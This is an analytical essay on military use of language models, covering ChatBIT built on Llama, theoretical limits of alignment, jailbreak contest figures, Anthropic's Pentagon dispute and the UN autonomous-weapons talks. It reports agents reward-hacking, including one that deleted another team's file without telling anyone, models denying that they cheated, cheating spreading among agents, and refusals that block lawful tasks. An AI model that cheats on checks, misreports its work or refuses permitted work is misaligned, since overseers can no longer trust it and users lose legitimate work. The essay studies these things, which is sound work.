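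Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. Meta had an interest in playing the story down, but the data set was small. If each record had 200 words, the set would be roughly 0.003 per cent of the size of Llama's original training data, which contained a trillion word fragments. That is too little to teach a model much about war, but it may be enough to redirect abilities the model already has, which is why adapting a published model is so inexpensive.

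Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found other Chinese military work with Llama. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program made moment-to-moment adjustments. In one simulation, this raised the jamming score by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at Norinco, an arms maker, explored using language models to control simulated troops in training exercises.

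Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised. Three days after the Reuters report, it announced that US national security agencies could use Llama, although the licence still prohibited military use, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. International rules have not effectively restricted such use either. Acen (2025) argues in *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* that global AI forums pay too little attention to military uses of open models. The PLA also needs Llama less now because Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai publish open models.

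The case is better evidence that a licence can fail than that the failure made anyone less safe. There is no public evidence that ChatBIT has harmed anyone. If Meta had never published Llama, the researchers would probably have adapted another open model or waited for a Chinese one, so the release may have done little more than save them some time.

### What training does

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters to get better at predicting the next word fragment. To predict well, it has to pick up grammar, facts and some ability to translate, summarise, plan and write code. These abilities are not tied to a particular purpose, so a model that can summarise a hospital's shift reports can also summarise intercepted radio messages.

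In the second stage, developers reward answers they like and penalise others, so that the model becomes more helpful and declines some requests. This makes certain responses less likely but leaves most of the underlying abilities in place. Developers can also remove material from the pretraining data, which may work for a specialised subject such as making a nerve agent. It would not work for military planning in general, because removing everything about logistics, maps and deadlines would make the model useless to civilians too.

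The claim about beneficial use is therefore right about abilities, but it also depends on people being able to recognise beneficial use from the request or the answer, and often they can't. ChatBIT's developers demonstrated the model with its correct description of the US Army Research Laboratory, which would be harmless in an encyclopedia. Meta objected to the user, since it allowed the US military to use the same model that it said the PLA could not use, and training can't teach a model which army deserves help.

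### Who can lift each constraint

The main constraints on a model's use are trained refusals, filters, licences and control of access. How well they work depends mostly on whether the model runs on its developer's computers or the user's.

Trained refusals are part of the model. The developer can change them, determined users can sometimes overcome them, and anyone with a copy of the model's files can remove them. Such refusals would have done little to stop ChatBIT, because few models would refuse to describe a laboratory or summarise a report.

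Filters are separate programs that check requests to a model and its answers, and block those they classify as dangerous. They can catch what the model's own refusals miss. But whoever runs the model also runs the filter, so an army with its own copy of the model can leave the filter out.

Licences and usage policies work by threatening consequences. An American defence contractor that broke Meta's terms could be sued or lose business, so the terms probably influence what it does. The PLA has little reason to fear legal action by Meta, and Cheung calls the military ban a "paper tiger". The developer can also waive its terms for a customer it favours. A central question in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is how far a government customer should have to accept such terms.

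Control of access is the strongest of the four. A company that keeps a model's files to itself can choose its customers, watch for misuse and close accounts. Apart from the company, only a thief or a government with legal power over it can hand the files to someone else. Once the company publishes them, it can't take them back. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) points out that even when the files stay secret, outsiders can recover some of a model's training data and imitate its behaviour from its answers alone.

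### A proof that training can't guarantee good behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that training which makes a behaviour rare, but still possible, cannot rule it out. They treat a model as a mixture of two parts, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly:

**model = α × (badly behaved part) + (1 − α) × (well-behaved part)**

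Here α is the share of the bad part before the model has read anything from the user. Training can make α tiny. But the shares change as the model reads, because text that is more typical of one part makes the model act more like it. The theorem says that if α is above zero, some text exists that will make the model behave almost exactly as the bad part does. The length of text that is enough to guarantee this, in sentences, is:

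**length = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) ÷ β**

In this formula, ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the bad part's, and β measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart from their output. The guaranteed length depends on α only through its logarithm, so if training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the length grows by only 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for some behaviours of Llama models, so for those behaviours a thousandfold reduction adds less than a sentence and a half.

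The proof depends on some demanding assumptions. The model must contain a coherent bad part that keeps behaving badly whatever it reads and stays distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes. This is a stronger condition than giving bad sentences a tiny probability, which a language model does for almost any sentence. Every sentence must also have a definite score for good or bad behaviour. Nobody knows how to separate a real model into two such parts, so when Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a Llama 2 model, they used a specially trained model as a stand-in for the bad part. They studied mild traits such as agreeableness. The model lost its good behaviour within a few sentences, much as the theory predicts, but this result may not carry over to something as different as helping with an air strike.

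They also found that β was about five times larger in the model with safety training than in one without it. From this, they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

The theorem covers only the model, not a filter that blocks its answer or a company that closes the user's account. Even a model that agrees to help can offer little if it knows nothing about the subject. Like the arithmetic of weapons testing, the theorem shows that the risk can't reach zero, but not how large it is.

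### Lower risk without a guarantee

Constraints can still make misuse much harder. In November 2026 Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public contest in which people tried to make AI models break their safety rules. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for the most resistant model to 11.4 per cent for the least. Success evidently depends a lot on skill, since only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded even once, although participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each.

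A patient attacker can succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. At 0.3 per cent, 100 independent attempts would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one success, and at 11.4 per cent success would be almost certain. A company that runs the model can notice somebody making 100 suspicious requests, and can suspend the account, correct the weakness or withdraw the model. But the company can't monitor a model that runs on an army's own computers. A hosted model is therefore a good deal safer than its refusal rate alone would suggest, while a downloaded model is less safe than its rate would suggest.

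Every technology with both civilian and military uses raises the same problem. Nothing in a truck or a satellite navigation receiver confines it to beneficial use either, and governments manage the danger with export controls and inspections, without expecting them to stop every misuse. The claim that language models can't be held to beneficial use is therefore not enough to rule out military AI, because the same reasoning would rule out trucks.

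The comparison is less reassuring for published models. Trucks wear out, and an army that gets one can't make a thousand copies for free, but Llama's files can be copied to any number of computers within a day. Doing much with them still requires skilled staff and suitable hardware, which limits the smallest groups more than it limits China.

### Agents that break their own users' rules

A model can also fail a user who has good intentions. Many companies now use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents sometimes cheat by taking shortcuts that pass the checks on their work without doing the job properly. Researchers call this reward hacking, because developers reward models for results during training, and a model can learn to get the reward by cheating.

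Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that it runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

The table combines figures from Gray Swan's website with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

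| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. That gap is too large to be chance, though the gap between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent may be. Developers can therefore do a great deal to reduce cheating, and a buyer's choice of model matters more than any general statement about language models. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA. Open models are also the easiest for an army to adapt without anyone's permission.

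Rates of cheating by AI models depend heavily on the situation, so they don't carry over directly to military work. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated.

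This matters for armed forces that want to use many agents together. Suppose a staff asks agents to check 1,000 target files for schools and hospitals, and one agent marks its files as checked without opening them. If the other agents can see its work, they may do the same. This common-mode failure would look to the staff like a completed safety check. Keeping agents from seeing one another's work would help, as would having people recheck a random sample of files.

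### Commercial models in weapons and targeting

*The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) considers what could happen if armed forces put models like these into the weapons themselves. Vincent Boulanin, who directs AI research at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sees potential benefits. Current recognition software mostly labels separate objects. A model that understands whole scenes might work out why people are running towards a vehicle, or recognise that a soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. It could also let a weapon adapt to situations its designers didn't foresee.

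Each benefit has a corresponding danger. A model that misreads a scene could send a weapon against civilians, one that misunderstands a spoken order could send the weapon across a border, and one that adapts freely could adopt a plan its commander never intended. Enemies could plant misleading material in the public text and images that developers use for training. Boulanin also worries about gradual changes, such as faster fighting and commanders who feel more detached from it.

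He concludes that generative AI mostly worsens familiar risks rather than creating fundamentally new ones. In April 2025, the risks of putting it into weapons seemed to him to outweigh the benefits. Models have become far more reliable since then, so that judgement may no longer hold for every use. His complaint that nobody has a sound method for predicting when such a model will fail is harder to dismiss.

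Boulanin rejects simply accepting the risk, and thinks the major powers would never agree to avoid it by abandoning the technology. He therefore recommends reducing it by giving each system one well-defined job, limiting its targets, area and time, and retesting it after every significant update. These measures are sensible, but they remove much of the reason for using a general-purpose model.

Khlaaf and colleagues, from the AI Now Institute and the messaging service Signal, are more worried about targeting. They argue that governments have concentrated on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected its existing use in finding people to attack. A 2023 US order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. By a standard estimate, training the 13-billion-parameter Llama model behind ChatBIT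 took less than a thousandth of that, so the rule would not have applied to it.

Their main concern is personal data. Commercial models learn from huge collections of text that include details of people's lives, and an army could use such a model to help decide whom to watch or attack. They want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and suggest that armed forces may need to keep their AI entirely separate from commercial models. Separation would also give enemies fewer ways to tamper with military systems.

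Their strongest example of harm is Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly scored people in Gaza, which they acknowledge was not a general-purpose model. A military can build a dangerous targeting tool from its own surveillance data, however carefully companies remove personal data from theirs. Separate military models would also have much less data to learn from. Each army decides for itself whether to use separate models, so separation would not stop another country's researchers from downloading Llama. Removing personal data before the model is published would at least limit what they got.

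### When safeguards obstruct lawful work

Safeguards designed for civilians can block lawful military questions, because a filter can't easily identify who is asking. Soldiers may lawfully ask how far a bomb's fragments travel or which building in a compound holds weapons, but the same questions might be alarming from an anonymous member of the public.

As with Patriot, a setting that suits one population can work badly in another. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one in ten harmless requests that mention weapons, and nothing else. If one in 100 civilian requests mentions weapons, the filter blocks one request in 1,000, which few customers would notice. If 80 in 100 requests from a targeting staff mention them, it blocks 80 in 1,000.

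Some of the work that safeguards block would protect people. An analyst estimating civilian casualties has to discuss bombs and bodies, and software that won't describe wounded people can't help anyone recognise a wounded soldier whom the law protects. A model with safeguards that block these tasks may add more risk than one that does them.

Poor work from a model is more dangerous than an outright refusal, because an analyst can see a refusal and do the job by hand. A model might leave violent details out of a summary, or give a vague answer where it could have given an exact one, and a hurried officer might take the result as complete. Nobody appears to have published good figures on how often this happens in military use. An armed force could measure this by giving a model hundreds of lawful tasks with known answers, counting its refusals and errors, and comparing the results with its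 performance on similar civilian tasks.

Developers can make a version with fewer refusals for military customers. That should reduce the obstruction, but it also removes a barrier for a user inside the force who wants help with something unlawful. Logging every request and restricting access to the model would recover some of that protection. The force would still have to let someone outside the chain of command read the logs, since a commander who gives an unlawful order is unlikely to report it.

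## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons

In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on limits to the Pentagon's use of its language model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides were still in court in late November.

### From contract to exclusion

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon was already using Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In September it insisted on terms allowing "all lawful uses". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises a court petition in which Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except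 those two.

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with some help from Claude. Press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei has said the company never objected to any particular operation. Also in January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into the Pentagon's AI contracts.

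Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The war with Iran began a day later, when Claude was reportedly still part of Maven. On 6 March the Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

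According to Amodei, officials had also threatened before the deadline to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. But the threats are compatible if the danger is that a supplier will withhold something essential, which is close to what the Pentagon later argued in court. An urgent danger is harder to reconcile with six more months of use, although replacing software on classified systems takes time.

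### What Amodei argued

In his public refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both choosing and attacking targets. He does not argue that they are inherently too dangerous, and says they "may prove critical for our national defense". He calls partially autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy.

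He gives two reasons for keeping Claude out of them for now: the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough", and without proper oversight, nobody can count on such weapons to show the critical judgment that professional troops show every day. He says the guardrails these weapons need "don't exist today". He also says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept.

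Better models could resolve the objection about reliability, but resolving the one about oversight would also require new rules and controls. His objection to mass domestic surveillance is different because he considers it incompatible with democratic values, and a more accurate model would only make such surveillance more effective.

Amodei's argument has gaps. He did not name a failure rate or a test that would satisfy Anthropic, so the Pentagon could not know when the restriction would end. He also wrote that the company would not knowingly provide a product that puts American troops and civilians at risk. No weapon could meet that standard if it were taken literally. He presumably meant too much risk, but that requires a baseline, and the one he offered was the judgment of trained professionals, who also make fatal errors, as the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries did.

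The two sides also used different definitions. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think the rupture resulted partly from the difference between Amodei's "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems". The Pentagon's category includes weapons that an operator supervises and can halt. It is unclear whether Amodei's does, because a person who watches a weapon and can stop it is not "entirely" out of the loop.

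### Law, policy and the need to keep up

The Pentagon answered that existing law and its own rules already govern how it uses AI, so it needs no further limits from a supplier. Gregory Allen, who helped write the US military's AI policy, partly supports this. In *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026), he says that the policy allows new offensive autonomous weapons but subjects them to extra technical and procedural checks, and that he thinks the system works.

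But a use can be lawful even if the model is bad at it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had not legislated on the reliability of the Pentagon's AI models as of April. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests, but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive and waive the senior review it requires. A contract term is harder to remove because both parties must agree to change it, which gives Anthropic a reason to want one and the Pentagon a reason to resist it.

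In April, Hegseth gave senators another of the Pentagon's arguments: "We absolutely have to stay ahead." Allen said that the United States leads in the performance of military AI, but that Russia has been willing to introduce the technology faster because it cares much less about civilian casualties and friendly fire.

Amodei also wants democracies to use AI to defeat their autocratic adversaries, and says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. So the disagreement is over whether fully autonomous weapons would help. Fielding a weapon a year early is an advantage only if it works, and a weapon that attacks its own side's troops helps the enemy. If both rivals lower their standards at the same pace, neither gains much and both have more accidents.

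The competitive argument would be stronger if a rival had fielded weapons too fast for people to react to, and if only a general-purpose model could counter them. There is little sign of that yet. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia seem to have used small, narrow models on cheap hardware. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that language models would currently add value to autonomous weapons. If they are right, the Pentagon lost almost nothing from Anthropic's restriction in early 2026, and the restriction prevented very little harm.

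### A supplier's veto as a risk

Hegseth's main complaint was that Anthropic was seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", a charge he made in a post quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company can't expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

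An army that depends on a product faces a risk if the supplier can withhold it, and the size of that risk depends on how the supplier could do so. Anthropic might have sued for breach of contract or declined to supply the next version, but a contract term can't make software stop in the middle of an operation.

The Pentagon at first suggested that Anthropic had something like a remote off switch for Claude. Anthropic says it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is on classified systems. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the company's case in California, found in March that the government had not rebutted this, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The government then said that its "true concern" was limits that Anthropic might build into a new version before delivery and that the Pentagon's tests might miss. Law & Crime reports that Anthropic called this a retreat.

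The revised concern is more plausible because trained refusals remain part of the model wherever it is deployed. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. An unexpected refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. But if Anthropic had signed an "any lawful use" contract, somebody would still have had to find the refusals and retrain the model to remove them.

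Every AI supplier poses some form of this risk. An army can reduce it by testing each new version before installing it, keeping the old one until the tests are finished and having a second supplier ready. These precautions would also help if a supplier went bankrupt or an update contained a bug.

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March the company challenged the designations in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed financial harm to a single company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The final rulings in the two cases came a month apart.

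| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | An older law on military purchasing, with a narrower definition of risk | A 2018 law on technology supply chains |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it was about a contract term |
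| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, and any error in the timing was harmless |

Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She called the record behind the government's actions "slim" in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The D.C. Circuit said it had no quarrel with her conclusions under the narrower law, but the designation it upheld remains in force.

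Differences between the laws don't explain the courts' disagreement about motive as easily. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the Washington ruling, relied on timing. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and Amodei had published a long article in January calling for limits on AI weapons, yet the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's position in the negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Timing can't separate the two motives, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same public statement. Hegseth's post attacked both the refusal and the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

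On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

### Is training a model "manipulating" it?

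Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk is the danger that somebody will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The purpose or effect of these acts must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function or use. Congress wrote this definition before any army used large language models, and the judges had to decide whether it covers a developer that openly trains a model to refuse some tasks.

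The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) holds that Anthropic's restrictions on Claude fall within a definition that covers manipulating a product's design so as to deny its user a function. Anthropic concedes that it builds in these restrictions to stop Claude from doing things the company wants to prevent. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't reach a model already on classified systems, but this didn't help its case because it trains every new version. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

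Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it applies only to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which favours Katsas, because it would hardly have needed the word there if every item required malice. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of things that spies and saboteurs do, which favours Henderson. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

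The majority's reading also seems to cover every developer of language models, since they all train their models. It would then be largely up to the defense secretary to decide which suppliers are too risky. CCIA, a trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

Henderson's distinction between open and hidden limits is also useful outside the courtroom, because a commander can plan around a limit that the supplier has disclosed but not around a hidden one. But even an honest developer can't list everything a language model will refuse. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined his opinion, called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block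 US Supply-Risk Label*.

Amodei argues against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons for much the same reason. A model that is too unpredictable for an army to trust it to keep working is also too unpredictable to choose whom to kill. Switching to another company's model would solve this only if that model were more predictable or its maker removed unwanted refusals faster.

### What other companies accepted

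OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. The wording OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes, and bars it from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

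That condition may still allow many autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but not a human in the loop. If the policy doesn't require a person to control a particular weapon, OpenAI's clause doesn't either, and the Pentagon can change the policy.

OpenAI's technical limits may do more. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, which would keep them off the weapons themselves, and that it would run its own safety systems. Those systems can block requests, so OpenAI seems to have kept at least as much technical power to refuse as the Pentagon feared in Anthropic's case. However, OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording.

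On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Its stated aims were to combine data, improve awareness of the battlefield and help people make decisions. None of these aims requires a model to select and attack targets by itself. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders can't compare their limits with the ones Anthropic wanted.

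Any limits the companies kept may not last. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A company that discovers a serious weakness in its model may now hesitate to restrict its use or even mention the problem.

### A dispute about risk, or about who decides?

The two sides disagreed less about Claude's immediate use than their dispute suggests. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Trump told Time magazine in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions. If the dispute had been only about the risk of today's models, the two sides could have agreed on a temporary ban and the tests for lifting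 it. They could have started with the joint research Anthropic offered.

So the dispute was mainly about who decides. The majority in Washington wrote that the president and the secretary of war must determine how to "balance the competing risks", as quoted in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other contractors. He claims only the right not to sell a product for a use he thinks it can't perform safely. The designation went further than choosing another contractor, because it also stops other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

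Who decides also affects the risk. Suppose the Pentagon wrongly approves ten out of every 100 dangerous uses of a model. If the supplier can also refuse, and independently catches half of those ten, only five go ahead. But if the supplier also blocks five out of every 100 sound uses, the military loses those. A second veto reduces harmful uses but increases missed opportunities, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

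Anthropic is well placed to know how often Claude fails and in what ways, while the Pentagon knows the mission's purpose and what will happen if nobody carries it out. Deciding how many failures are acceptable is a judgment about war, and there is a good case for leaving it to officials who answer to voters. But those officials need the supplier's honest account of the failures to judge well, and punishing the supplier for its warnings makes it less likely to give one.

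Congress could also set the rules. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, announced a bill that would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance and require a person to decide "when and how" to launch autonomous weapons. Lee notes that these rules align closely with Anthropic's demands. The bill may be looser on weapons, because a person could launch a drone that then chose its own targets. But it would apply to every supplier's model, while Anthropic's terms covered only Claude.

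## The UN talks on banning or restricting autonomous weapons

A law like Slotkin's bill would bind only the United States. Common rules for other armies would require a treaty, which diplomats have discussed in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to keep working until 2028, but they did not agree that the result would be a treaty.

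### How one state can stop the talks

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, each about one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). A sixth protocol could cover autonomous weapons.

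The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal. If each state independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, at least one would object 72 per cent of the time. In practice objections aren't random, and Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, points out that the rule lets individual great powers block decisions. A majority could write a treaty faster, but no state would have to join it, and the states with the most advanced weapons might stay out.

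Since 2017 most of the work has taken place in a group of governmental experts that any member state can attend. In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The instrument could be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines. The group met for 30 days over three years under Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

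### What the September report says

The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A Ukrainian drone that follows a target its pilot has marked would not meet this description, because a person selected the target. Patriot in automatic mode probably meets it, even though its crew can stop a launch.

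An earlier draft required the weapon and the technology to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari explains that the group made a weapon's boundaries less clear by dropping this phrase. Under the earlier wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was clearly not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the parts operate together. In a network where any sensor can pass a target to any launcher, nobody may be able to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. If targeting software like Maven could also feed targets to a drone that attacks without approval, it might therefore count as part of a weapon, and might then need a legal review.

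The July draft was fairly demanding on predictability and human control. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft prohibited using these weapons where nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for weapons that identify, select and attack targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. It also listed specific measures for keeping human judgement and control.

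In den Bosch changed parts of the draft the day before the group adopted it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that meeting, records his reasons. He deleted one paragraph because some states thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened their existing duties. He also changed a passage about understanding the weapons so that it called only for people to be able to understand them, because it is difficult to ensure that they do. This is a concession, since engineers may be able to understand a weapon that confuses its crew, as Patriot sometimes did.

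He later told the member states that the adopted version requires control and human judgement, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. States still disagree about what control means. In March the US delegation had opposed the phrase "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Russia explained in September at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a preparatory meeting, that it accepts the phrase but wants each state to choose the form of control.

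At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through major changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) takes a similar view of the report but calls it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The Review Conference in November

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the issue. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) cites the resolution as evidence of broad support for international controls, but such a vote commits a government to very little. Jurist's *UN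 arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

On the first day, 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers such as the European Union. Delegates moved into informal sessions to get around Russia's veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

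Russia argues that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and in September it added that they could reduce harm to civilians. That is possible, as Arkin has long argued, but if the Ukrainian investigators are right about Zaporizhzhia, Russia's own use of these weapons is poor evidence for the claim.

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text changed in the last days of the conference. Løvold writes for a publication that favours a treaty, but the changes are clear enough.

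| Stage | Proposed task for the expert group |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

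Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" or any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Negotiators announced the deal at 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

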